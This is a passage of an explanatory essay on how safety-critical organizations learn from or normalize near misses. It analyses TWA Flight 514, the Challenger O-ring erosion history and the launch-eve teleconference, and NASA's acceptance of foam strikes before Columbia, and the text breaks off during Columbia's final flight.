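# Learning from Near Misses and Normalization of Deviance in Safety-Critical Organizations

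## What near misses are and the two ways organizations respond to them

A near miss is an event that could have ended in an accident but did not, through luck or because a last safeguard worked. Airlines, nuclear plants and hospitals have many more near misses than accidents, and safety researchers have long studied how organizations respond to them. Some organizations collect their near misses and change how they work, while others find reasons why the events were not serious and grow used to them. Much of the vocabulary comes from aviation, as does a case with traces of both responses, the crash of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514.

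### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, Flight 514, a Boeing 727, hit a hillside in Virginia about 25 nautical miles northwest of Dulles International Airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had diverted to Dulles because crosswinds had stopped landings at Washington National. When they were 44 miles out at 7,000 feet, the Dulles controller cleared them for the approach to runway 12 without giving an altitude. The captain took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport.

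The approach chart helped mislead the captain, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975). Its overhead view gave a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet between a radio beacon at Front Royal and a navigation point called Round Hill. Its side view began only six miles from the airport and showed 1,800 feet. During the descent, the captain noticed the 3,400-foot minimum, discussed it with his crew and decided that it did not apply because they were not on that stretch of the route. The aircraft struck rock at about 1,675 feet.

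About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach. Their captain saw 1,800 feet on the chart's side view, overlooked the higher minimum and descended. They landed normally. When they went over the chart afterwards, they realized that they had been at 1,800 feet about 25 miles out, before Round Hill. They reported it to their company, which since January 1974 had let its pilots report safety problems anonymously and without risk of punishment.

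The FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, a later account of the crash by the Federal Aviation Administration (the US aviation regulator, which also runs air traffic control), identifies the airline as United. In its investigation, United spoke to FAA staff at the Dulles tower and came to believe that controllers would in future give this clearance at about 30 miles and watch the flights on radar when they had time. It also showed the chart to several of its own pilots, who all read it correctly. United then decided that it had nothing to recommend to the FAA and no procedure of its own to change. It sent its crews a notice, which first reminded them that "cleared for approach" generally left them on their own.

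No other airline got that warning. According to the FAA, the crash might not have happened if the notice had circulated more widely. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, attributes this to the lack of any mechanism for telling other airlines. That is only part of the explanation, because United could have written to the FAA but decided it did not need to. TWA had written to the FAA in 1970 about the same kind of clearance.

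### Anomaly, near miss, precursor, incident, accident

An anomaly is any departure, dangerous or not, from what the design or the rules lead people to expect. For instance, the controllers' radar map at Dulles did not show Round Hill because the updated maps were still on order. That omission by itself put nobody in danger. United's descent to 1,800 feet where the chart required 3,400 was a much worse anomaly.

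It was also a near miss, and luck apparently prevented an accident. The crew found their error after landing, and nothing in the published account suggests that a controller or an instrument caught it sooner. The official US table *Number of Pilot-Reported Near Midair Collisions (NMAC)* distinguishes cases where only chance kept two aircraft apart, typically by less than 100 feet, from cases where a collision was probable until one of the pilots acted.

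A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of a known path to an accident. One here was an approach clearance that left the altitude to the crew while they were still far from the airport. Another flight received such a clearance about half an hour before TWA 514. Its pilot asked for the minimum altitude, and the controller gave it and offered to guide him down by radar. The precursor occurred at least three times in two months, and the outcomes were a question over the radio, an undetected error and a crash.

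Experts disagree about how broadly to define "precursor." Carroll's *Knowledge Management in High-Hazard Industries* (2004) defines precursors as events that must occur for an accident to happen. The National Academy of Engineering's *A Note on Definitions* (2004) likewise limits the term to events in the accident chain, but notes that some people include shifts in an organization's culture. The narrower definition let the Academy's members discuss how an organization should look for precursors without counting the organization itself as one. A sensible compromise is to include a condition such as a misleading chart but not a whole culture.

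In aviation, an accident is an event that kills or seriously injures someone or substantially damages the aircraft. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety. Near misses are therefore incidents, but many incidents don't come close to being accidents.

### Why organizations need events that were not accidents

A safe industry has few accidents to learn from. In 1929 there were 51 fatal crashes of commercial aircraft, about one for every million miles flown. At that rate there would now be more than 7,000 a year, according to an LSE blog review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls*. AOPA, an association of US aircraft owners and pilots, points out that the United States recently went 15 years without a major crash.

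Errors that could cause accidents are common. Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University, quoted in *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016), said that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of commercial flights. Very few of those errors lead to an accident.

*Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), a well-known paper in organization theory, examines how organizations interpret infrequent events in their own history and draw lessons from them. It describes a tension between the need to agree on what an event meant, so that people can act on it together, and the need to be right about it. The methods that March and colleagues observed guarantee neither agreement nor accuracy.

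TWA 514 shows how hard this is even with a cockpit recording and weeks of public hearings. The National Transportation Safety Board split three to two. The majority blamed the crew's decision to descend, and traced that decision to unclear procedures that had left pilots and controllers with different ideas of who was responsible for what. If that is right, new rules are needed. The two dissenters thought that the terminology had confused nobody. They believed the controller had failed to apply an existing rule requiring him to give an altitude, and the pilot had failed to keep to the chart or ask, which would mean that the existing rules needed to be better used.

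A near miss usually leaves much less evidence than that, and it has an ambiguity of its own. It shows that a defence was needed and also that the defence held. Take the pilot who queried his clearance half an hour before the crash. One can say that the system worked, because he asked and got an answer. One can equally say that the safety of everyone on board depended on his asking. Both are true, and an organization has to decide which to act on. 50SkyShades' *US airlines learning from accident close calls but they can try*, a trade-press report on airline research, describes the same choice between proof of success and evidence of vulnerability. (Where luck alone prevented the accident the happy reading is simply wrong, but from inside the organization a lucky flight can look much like a well-defended one.)

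Asking a few pilots to read a chart will nearly always fail to reveal a flaw that misleads only an occasional crew. If one pilot in a hundred misreads a chart, the chance that five pilots chosen at random all read it correctly is about 95 percent. United's investigation had this problem. Because several pilots read the chart correctly, it was reasonable to think that the chart was fine and one crew had made a mistake.

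Some near misses are false alarms. AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* argues that telling them from warnings is surprisingly difficult, both before and after an accident. A run of near misses makes this harder, because it tempts people to conclude wrongly either that an accident is overdue or that near misses are all that will ever happen.

### Correction and acceptance

When an organization responds with correction, people report a near miss and work out how it happened. The organization then changes its equipment, procedures or training and checks that the change worked.

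When an organization accepts a near miss, someone notes the event and finds a reason why it was not serious, and operations continue. When something similar happens again, people compare it with the last event, which turned out all right, rather than with the original design or rule. Unless the new event is plainly worse, it looks normal, and surviving it gives them one more reason to expect to survive the next. Nobody has to hide anything for this to happen, and there may well be a file, an analysis and a signature.

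The FAA's handling of the ambiguous clearance had some of these features. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the warnings back to 1967, when the US Air Force questioned who was responsible for keeping aircraft clear of the ground during an approach. The FAA replied that it would require controllers to include altitude information in approach clearances, but the change it made did not require this. In July 1970 TWA wrote that the situation was potentially disastrous. That December the FAA sent its controllers a notice about the possible misunderstanding, but it cancelled the notice in June 1971. After the crash, FAA witnesses testified that they had not known the clearance could be misunderstood, but the Board did not accept this. The FAA then changed its procedures so that controllers would give altitude restrictions on such approaches, a change similar to the one it had described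 to the Air Force seven years earlier.

This was neglect more than full acceptance, since there is no sign that FAA officials reviewed each premature descent and judged it tolerable. Full acceptance is what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls normalization of deviance, the gradual process in which an organization redefines repeated signals of danger as acceptable. She developed the concept in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers and engineers had come to accept damage to its booster rocket seals.

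In normalization of deviance, the standard itself moves, usually in the open and through the proper channels. The people involved believe they are complying, so an inspector looking for violators may find none. This differs from knowingly breaking a rule, as when a pilot flies below a minimum to save time. In that case the remedy is to enforce the rule. People often lose this distinction by using the phrase "normalization of deviance" for any sloppy habit or broken rule.

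Something similar had happened with the altitudes printed on approach charts. Controllers used a separate set of minimum altitudes, which pilots could not see, and often legitimately cleared aircraft to descend below the published ones. Pilots testified that they had grown used to this and frequently did not know where they were in relation to the terrain on their charts. For a few months in 1970, the FAA's manual for pilots also advised them to start descending to the "approach" altitude as soon as possible after receiving an approach clearance. The FAA removed that sentence in May 1970 without marking the change on the page, and some pilots never noticed, so a pilot in 1974 could still have been following the FAA's earlier advice.

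### Five questions to ask of any anomaly

Correction and acceptance can both start with the same paperwork, so a report or an analysis does not show whether an organization is correcting a problem or accepting it. Five questions, written for this reference and not taken from an established test, can help distinguish the two. United's near miss of October 1974 shows how to use them.

1. Did anyone record it? Yes, thanks to the airline's anonymous programme. The FAA had no formal system through which pilots or controllers could report unsafe procedures around airports, and witnesses told the National Transportation Safety Board that people kept quiet for fear of punishment. (The confidential reporting system that the FAA and NASA set up in 1976 was partly a response to this crash.)

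2. Did anyone compare it with the original standard? Yes. The crew measured their descent against the minimum altitude on the chart. The wrong comparison would have been with earlier flights that had gone low and landed safely.

3. Did anyone find its cause? In part. United identified a misunderstanding among flight crews and addressed that. The gap in the chart's side view and the practice of giving the clearance far from the airport were still there in December, and the Board listed both as contributing factors.

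4. Did anyone make a change and check it? United made two changes, the notice and the understanding with the tower, and the second evidently did not take hold. Controllers were supposed to give the clearance at about 30 miles, and Flight 514 received it at 44.

5. Does operation stop while the anomaly stays unexplained? It did not. This is the most demanding of the questions, and nobody could apply it to every anomaly: if crews make a hazardous error on two flights in three, an airline that stopped for each one would never fly. But a stop can be narrow. The Board concluded that the controller should either have given Flight 514 an altitude or have held back the approach clearance until it reached a published part of the route, which on its course meant Round Hill. Either rule, applied from October, would have left the runway open and cost little more than some extra words on the radio.

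## How damaged O-rings became acceptable before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters that a pair of rubber O-rings should have sealed. NASA had many near misses to interpret before the accident, whereas United Airlines had only one before TWA 514. According to the flight record of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), usually called the Rogers Commission, O-rings came back burned, heated or with soot behind them from 14 of the 24 earlier shuttle flights. Engineers examined most of this damage, and managers cleared the next flight every time.

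### The joint and its design standard

Morton Thiokol built the boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Each booster was a stack of steel cases filled with fuel. Where two cases met, a tongue on the rim of one fitted into a U-shaped slot on the next. Two O-rings ran around the joint to close the narrow gap between the metal faces, and putty on the inside shielded them from the heat. At ignition, the rising pressure was meant to push on the putty, compress the air behind it and force the primary ring into the gap, with the secondary ring as a backup. Another pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle. The joint that failed on Challenger was a "field joint", which workers assembled at the launch site.

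The design made no allowance for hot gas eroding the O-rings. Neither NASA nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch them. A NASA rule of June 1977 also required systems of this kind to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that the shuttle could still end its mission successfully after one failure.

The joint fell short of this before any shuttle flew. In a 1977 test, Thiokol pumped water into a case at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. Its engineers had calculated that pressure would close the joint, but the gap at the primary ring opened by as much as 0.052 inches. This movement, which they called joint rotation, mattered because a ring can only seal while it touches the metal on both sides. Thiokol did not expect it to cause serious trouble, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, did, and he wrote that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted two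 memos, which his branch chief signed, warning of catastrophic failure and complaining that the joint used the ring in a way that violated industry and government practice. The Commission found no reply to either memo.

In 1980 NASA classified the joint as "Criticality 1R", where the R stood for redundant, meaning that if one ring failed, the other would hold. But according to the same document, nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once pressure had passed 40 percent of its maximum. Marshall dropped the R in December 1982, after further tests. Under the new classification, a single failure could destroy the shuttle, which broke the fail-safe rule, so in March 1983 NASA headquarters signed a waiver (a formal permission to fly with a known departure from a requirement). Several of the managers involved told the Commission that they had still expected the secondary ring to work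 in all but the worst cases.

### From the first erosion to an accepted risk

The second shuttle flight, in November 1981, came back with 0.053 inches burned from a primary O-ring. No booster recovered later had deeper primary O-ring erosion in a field joint. Nobody mentioned the damage at the headquarters review before the next flight or entered it in Marshall's problem-tracking system. Thiokol attributed the erosion to holes in the putty that had let a narrow jet of gas strike the ring at one spot. In April 1983 inspectors found signs of heat on O-rings in both nozzle joints, and again nobody raised the issue at the next review.

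That changed with flight 41-B in February 1984, when rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint both eroded. Thiokol filed a problem report, and the matter went to the Flight Readiness Review. In this chain of meetings, the contractor certified its hardware to the project managers at Marshall (Level III), who reported to the shuttle programme office in Houston (Level II) and finally to headquarters (Level I). Thiokol had calculated that a gas jet could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring missing 0.095 inches had still held in a laboratory test. Headquarters therefore approved the next flight, 41-C, while accepting that some erosion might occur. The margin was about 5 percent. One Marshall engineer described Thiokol's plans for resolving the problem as very weak.

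Headquarters also asked for a formal review of the joints. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 and delivered the final answer in August 1985, and eight shuttles flew in between.

Meanwhile, one of the safety checks was making the damage more frequent. Before launch, technicians pumped air between the two rings to see whether they leaked. Because the putty could hide a bad ring at low pressure, they raised the test pressure in stages, but the higher pressure left more holes in the putty for hot gas to come through. Damage to nozzle rings rose from 12 percent of flights to 56 percent and then 88 percent as the pressure increased. NASA and Thiokol knew this but kept the higher pressure because it made the leak check more reliable.

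Two more flights in 1984 had eroded rings, and the next two had none. Flight 51-C launched on 24 January 1985 with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest so far. Gas got past the primary ring in two field joints and, in one of them, heated the secondary ring, which had never happened before. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, found coal-black grease between the rings. He considered this much worse than a jet of gas striking a ring that had already sealed, because here the ring was burning while it was still sealing.

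In a February 1985 analysis, Thiokol noted that low temperature made such leaks more likely and warned that the next flight could behave the same way. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". In bench tests that spring, engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and then moved the plates apart. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact with the plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

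### A launch constraint and six waivers

In June 1985 Thiokol took apart a nozzle joint from flight 51-B, flown that April. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and had apparently never sealed. This was a near miss by any reasonable definition, because the secondary ring, the joint's last defence, had held but had itself eroded by 0.032 inches.

Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's definition, a constraint applied to an open problem until somebody had resolved it or had good reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for each of the next six flights, and again for Challenger. He told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the latest data at the readiness review and showing that they were within past experience.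 He justified flying by saying that the ring on 51-B had probably been unable to seal from the start, that the putty had hidden this during a leak check at the old, lower pressure, and that the higher-pressure check would catch any such ring in future.

This explanation was plausible for one bad ring, but the astronaut Sally Ride, a member of the Commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if the erosion calculation had failed for the nozzle, there was reason to doubt the one for the field joint too. Marshall put no constraint on the field joint, and a stronger leak check could not help a good ring that was too cold to stay in contact with the metal as it moved.

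Managers at Levels I and II apparently never learned of the constraint. Headquarters did hear, in a detailed briefing on erosion in August 1985, that the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was the most critical problem, but also that it was safe to keep flying. By then Boisjoly had warned Thiokol's vice president of engineering in writing that the company could lose a flight and its crew. Thiokol set up a task force to find a fix, but on 1 October one of its managers, Robert Ebeling, began a report with "HELP!" and complained of constant delays.

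Five of the six flights that Mulloy had cleared by waiver came back with damaged O-rings. In December 1985, Marshall asked for long-open problems to be closed, and Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problem while the task force was still working on it. When the Commission asked the engineer why he had written the request, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, somebody at Marshall marked the problem as closed. Mulloy said that the closure was a mistake and that he had rejected the proposal.

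### Vaughan's cycle and its causes

Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) finds a repeating five-step cycle in the history of O-ring damage. A signal of danger appears, officials acknowledge it, engineers review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies.

The warning sign after flight 41-B was a charred O-ring. Thiokol acknowledged the damage in the problem report, and Marshall reviewed the calculation and the laboratory test. Headquarters then accepted the risk, and 41-C flew on 6 April 1984. The decision also affected later launches, because a burned ring was now a predicted and quantified result.

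When 51-C returned the following January, the signs of a problem were stronger. Mulloy ordered a summary of every case of erosion to date, and Thiokol produced its most detailed analysis so far. Headquarters then accepted the risk based on a one-page chart that cited the rings' limited exposure to gas, their redundancy, and the readiness review for 41-C. The next shuttle flew in April. An earlier decision to accept the risk had become part of the evidence for accepting it again, although the damage was now of a different kind and NASA had officially given up the claim of redundancy in 1982.

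One of the three causes Vaughan names is the culture of the group that worked on the boosters, meaning the shared beliefs its members built up as they made decisions together. *System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, explains how the evidence shaped those beliefs. Signals were mixed because a flight with damage often came before one with less or none, which seemed to confirm that a fix had worked. Some signals were weak because the circumstances looked too unusual to recur (flight 51-C followed what Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida history), and others became routine. Many parts of the shuttle had anomalies on every mission, so a damaged ring stood out less at the time than it does in a later account focused on the rings.

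The second cause is what she calls the culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for money every year and had promised a shuttle that flew often and on time. It stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, but could not easily find the time and money to thoroughly study an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. People who had followed every procedure also felt they had done all they could for safety.

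Her third cause, structural secrecy, is the way an organization's structure hides how serious a problem is from the people who are supposed to oversee it, even if no one conceals anything. Senior reviewers relied on the project's own engineers for analysis, and each level passed on less than it received. Before the February 1985 review, 18 pages on erosion were cut to the single chart, which left out the point about temperature. Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager, described another example to the Commission. Projects had to log flight anomalies and send them to his office to be closed. When he went back through the logs, he found no O-ring erosion because the booster project had stopped counting it as an anomaly.

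### The teleconference on the eve of launch

On 27 January 1986, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. Thiokol's engineers in Utah were alarmed, and that evening they held a telephone conference with managers at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida. They argued that cold would harden the rubber O-rings, which Boisjoly compared to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. A stiff primary ring would move into place more slowly, and by the time it let gas through, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary ring to seal. Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, presented the conclusion that NASA should not launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

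Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, said he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said that he was appalled by their advice but that he would not launch over the contractor's objection. Mulloy argued that the data did not change the case for flying. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately with his colleagues, and they took about thirty.

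The engineers' case had gaps. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He relied on the soot from 51-C, but a flight at 75°F the previous October had also had soot behind its rings. The participants compared only flights with damage, so they missed a pattern that appears once the undamaged flights are included. Mulloy could also point to two tests at 30°F in which a ring had sealed in time, although not in a real joint. Aerossurance, an aviation safety consultancy, reports in *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* that Thiokol had used the same data before to support launches. Boisjoly partly confirmed this, saying that his main chart came unchanged from the August briefing, where flying had been called safe.

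The 53°F limit was the temperature of 51-C, the coldest flight until then and the one with the worst leak past a primary ring. Even the engineers who opposed the launch were treating a damaged flight as the edge of safe experience. Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying inside that range because bench tests showed the secondary ring keeping contact in the first 170 milliseconds.

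Once the line was muted, Jerald Mason, Thiokol's senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad and Boisjoly showed photographs of the soot, but each gave up when he saw he was getting nowhere. Mason asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The managers were reassured by a test in which a ring had still sealed with 0.125 inches cut away. Kilminster then went back on the line and recommended launching. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke up.

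Normally a contractor had to convince NASA that its hardware was ready to fly. That night, Lund testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the reversal until days later. The new standard was nearly impossible to meet. Feynman, another member of the Commission, remarked to Boisjoly that a proof that the seals would fail would have been wrong about five of the six, because only one failed.

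Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy, kept arguing after the others had stopped. He understood that the booster was qualified only down to 40°F. Mulloy replied that the figure meant the average temperature of the fuel, which McDonald thought absurd, since such a huge mass of fuel would barely cool in a few hours of extreme cold. Around midnight Mulloy and his superior telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. The launch director and the head of shuttle flights at headquarters did not hear of Thiokol's objection either.

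### Bad decisions, pressure or power?

The Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It found that Marshall's managers tended to keep serious problems to themselves, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, in order to accommodate a major customer. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, summarizes the charge as a failure to prevent a predictable accident.

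Vaughan began with much the same view. In Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she recalls choosing NASA as a typical case of misconduct, with "amoral, calculating managers". While working in the National Archives, she came to think that the Commission had misunderstood how NASA's people talked and therefore how they made decisions. It had assumed that a waiver meant recklessly ignoring a requirement, when it was a formal procedure. She concluded that the supposed violations she examined in depth had complied with NASA's rules.

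She seems to be mostly right, but NASA's own rules required launch constraints to go to Level II, and the 1985 constraint did not. Her statement that everyone at the agency knew about the problem is also too strong. The chief of the astronaut office called the joint "the secret seal", and NASA's chief engineer said he would have insisted on a new design if he had known in 1982 that the joint had no backup.

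Boisjoly gave more weight to pressure in his testimony. He said he had felt it in the tone of NASA's comments, although he accepted that managers were entitled to overrule him. Mason said the remarks had made little difference to him. Mulloy did not deny asking whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April, but said he had been objecting to a new temperature rule on the eve of a launch. Aerossurance notes that nobody ever proved the rumours that the White House wanted the shuttle in orbit for the president's State of the Union address. McDonald's book *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* also describes untruthful behaviour by people at NASA and Thiokol after the disaster. That behaviour damages their credibility as witnesses, but people may also lie about an honest mistake.

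In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Richard Feynman criticizes the reasoning used to accept O-ring damage. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000, which would mean expecting one loss in 300 years of daily flights. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail. Feynman replied that if a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. The formula for predicting erosion was also weak, since some of the measurements behind it were twice the fitted value.

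Feynman said that flying again because the last flight had survived was like playing Russian roulette. Vaughan, as Aerossurance quotes her, replies that "No one was playing 'Russian roulette'", since engineering analysis had convinced people that it was safe to fly. These positions are more compatible than they sound, because Vaughan is describing what people sincerely believed and Feynman is saying that their grounds for believing it were poor.

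Feynman found the same drift in the shuttle's main engines, which supports Vaughan. The original rule allowed parts to run for only half as long as two test samples had survived. When turbine blades cracked, NASA raised their limit to the earliest running time at which a crack had been found. Later it counted only a completely broken blade as a failure. If a different group working on different hardware relaxed its standards in the same way, the characters of a few booster managers cannot fully explain the drift.

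The sociologist Charles Perrow, in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*, objects that Vaughan attributes to culture what was really an exercise of power. The thirty-minute caucus supports his view. Four managers made the final decision, with a major customer waiting on the line, after the engineers had plainly stated their fears. Nobody asked Boisjoly to help write the new recommendation or asked whether he agreed with it. Vaughan does not treat power and culture as competing explanations. In her later chapter she criticizes the Commission for ignoring managers' power over engineers and how it stifled them, which comes close to granting part of Perrow's point. Power seems to explain the final evening better than culture does, but it explains less well why the joint was still flying after four years of burned rings, with engineers' analyses supporting each launch, or why the engineers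 had so little to support their case when they finally said no.

### Whether anyone could see the deviance at the time

Some critics complain that a decision can be called "deviant" only in hindsight. Vaughan partly agrees. She writes that flying with the O-ring flaw looked deviant to outsiders after the accident but normal to the people doing it. If the critics are right, telling an organization to watch for normalized deviance may not help much.

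Before the first shuttle flew, there were already written standards with which anyone could have compared a burned O-ring. The design allowed no erosion, the 1977 rule required a fail-safe system, and Ray's memos cited accepted practice for O-rings. Ebeling objected on principle because he thought O-rings should never be exposed to such heat. By December 1985 he believed that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He told his colleagues on the task force but, as he admitted to the Commission, "not the right people".

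Hindsight makes this problem much easier to pick out from the others, and NASA could not ground the shuttle for every anomaly, just as an airline could not stop flying for every crew error. But by the summer of 1985, the joint problem was well beyond an ordinary anomaly. The joint had no reliable backup, erosion had exceeded the predicted maximum, and Marshall itself had declared a constraint on launching. NASA did not need to know what would happen in January 1986 to stop flying at that point.

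## How foam strikes became acceptable before Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003 while returning from a 16-day science mission, killing all seven people aboard. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and made a hole in the front edge of the left wing, which let hot gas in during re-entry. Foam had been coming off the tank since the first shuttle flight in 1981. NASA knew this, just as it had known about the burned O-rings before the Challenger accident, and by 2003 it had also been through an inquiry and reforms. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA came to accept the foam loss, and concludes that the agency's culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

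### A requirement that no flight met

The tank held liquid oxygen and liquid hydrogen. Without foam, ice would have built up on it and could have broken off at launch. The orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, rode on the side of the tank, in the path of falling debris. Parts of its heat shield were so soft that a thumbnail could mark them. The original specification therefore prohibited the tank from shedding debris during the climb, apart from normal wear from heat. It also required the heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a US penny after a one-foot fall, on the assumption that only tiny particles would hit the orbiter.

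No flight met these requirements. After Columbia's first flight, technicians replaced more than 300 heat-shield tiles, and engineers said they would have had a hard time clearing the shuttle for launch if they had known how much debris to expect. The board found photographic evidence of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions for which pictures existed. On average, an orbiter landed with 143 dents in its tiles, 31 of them more than an inch across.

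Some of the largest pieces came from the bipod ramps, two hand-shaped wedges of foam covering the fittings that joined the tank to the front of the orbiter. The left ramp lost foam on at least seven of the 113 missions, or about one in ten of the 72 missions with pictures good enough to tell. NASA had overlooked two of the seven losses until the board asked it to review its old film.

### From a safety problem to a repair job

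When a serious problem occurred during a flight, NASA logged it as an In-Flight Anomaly and had to resolve it, or prove that it did not threaten the shuttle or its crew, before the next launch. When the left ramp first lost a large piece of foam, in June 1983, NASA logged an anomaly and closed it because technicians had repaired the orbiter's tiles. The review documents did not mention correcting the cause. In 1986 Arnold Aldrich, the manager who had found no O-ring erosion in his anomaly logs, described some earlier foam strikes to the Rogers Commission as an example of how well the programme managed risk.

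In December 1988, on the second flight after Challenger, debris left 707 marks on the shuttle Atlantis and knocked off a tile. The commander said it looked as if somebody had blasted the shuttle with a shotgun. By luck, the missing tile sat over a thick aluminium plate that covered an antenna, and he believed hot gas might otherwise have burned through. After this near miss, NASA traced the debris to insulation on the nose of a booster and switched to a better material. But the investigators had also recommended looking for ways to eliminate all debris, and they had pointed out that better records would make trends easier to see. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, NASA did not improve its monitoring of tile damage.

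By 1990 NASA's reviewers were calling foam damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning a repair job between flights. In March 1992, for the first time, NASA launched a shuttle while the foam anomaly from the previous flight was still open. That shuttle came back with two gouges in a panel on the front edge of its right wing. The panel was made of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard, heat-resistant material, and a panel of the same kind later failed on Columbia. NASA closed the case as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris".

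Another ramp loss in June 1992 caused the largest area of tile damage seen until then. One NASA office closed its anomaly report by calling the damage an "accepted risk", while another closed its own by saying that foam loss was not a safety issue. NASA defined an accepted risk as a threat that it understood but could not completely eliminate, in circumstances unlikely to recur. The other term, "no safety-of-flight issue", meant no threat at all. Neither definition fitted foam loss that happened on one flight in ten for reasons NASA had not established, but managers used both and over time stopped distinguishing between them. They also began to call foam strikes "in-family", meaning that NASA had seen such events before and believed it understood them.

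After an unusually damaging flight in 1997, NASA engineers thinned the foam on one part of the tank and drilled vent holes in it over nine missions. Managers closed the anomaly when shedding had fallen to an "acceptable level", which the board found was the level of earlier flights. Managers were now judging shedding by past experience instead of the original requirement.

### The foam loss on STS-112

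On 7 October 2002, 33 seconds into shuttle flight STS-112, a 4 by 5 by 12 inch piece of foam came off the left bipod ramp. It hit the ring attaching one of the boosters to the tank and left a dent three inches deep in the ring's insulation. NASA's photo analysts recommended logging an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss that it knew of. Managers at a meeting chaired by Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, decided against this and instead gave the tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix.

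Unlike an anomaly, an action did not need an answer before the next launch. This one was due on 5 December, more than three weeks after the planned launch of the next flight, STS-113. The due date then slipped past Columbia's flight, STS-107, as well.

At the readiness review for STS-113, on 31 October, the tank project's manager, Jerry Smelser, argued for flying. He said that foam loss had never been a safety-of-flight issue, that the ramp's design had not changed, and that the people who applied the foam all had more than 20 years' experience. He also said that the probability of losing foam was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The board found that the design had changed, and that the workers' experience did not reduce the chance of another loss, since the same process had just produced one. The remark about probability was true, but it could equally have been used to argue against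 flying.

NASA's safety office estimated a 99 percent chance that no foam would come off the same area. It counted only the 61 flights since the last bipod loss it knew of, which left out three earlier losses. It also treated the two ramps as equally likely to lose foam, although the right one had never been seen to lose any. The estimate was probably based on one loss in 61 flights with two ramps each, which is a rate of 0.8 percent. At the board's rate of one in ten, the left ramp had a nearly one in five chance of losing foam on at least one of the next two flights.

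Bryan O'Connor, NASA's head of safety, questioned the reasoning, and those at the meeting agreed to call the foam an "accepted risk" instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue". The new label was more honest, but nobody changed the tank or updated the hazard analysis. STS-113 flew at night, so there were no pictures to show whether it lost foam. The review documents for STS-107 omitted the loss on STS-112 because the rules required discussion only of anomalies, and the loss had been classified as an action.

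Managers had reasons to want STS-113 to launch on time. It was due to bring home a space station crew who were approaching their limit of 180 days in orbit. NASA had also promised to launch Node 2, a section of the station, by 19 February 2004 to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress after cost overruns. Meeting that date required ten flights in less than 16 months, and headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it. Senior managers denied there was undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the board sided with the workforce. However, it concluded only that the schedule may have begun to influence decisions about STS-112.

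### Columbia's last flight

Columbia launched on 16 January 2003. The next day, analysts reviewing the film saw a large piece of debris hit the left wing about 82 seconds after liftoff. They had never seen such a large piece hit an orbiter so late in the climb. No camera had a clear view of the impact, and one that might have helped was out of focus. The analysts emailed a video clip to hundreds of people, and their chair, Bob Page, asked a senior manager, Wayne Hale, about getting the military to photograph the wing in orbit.

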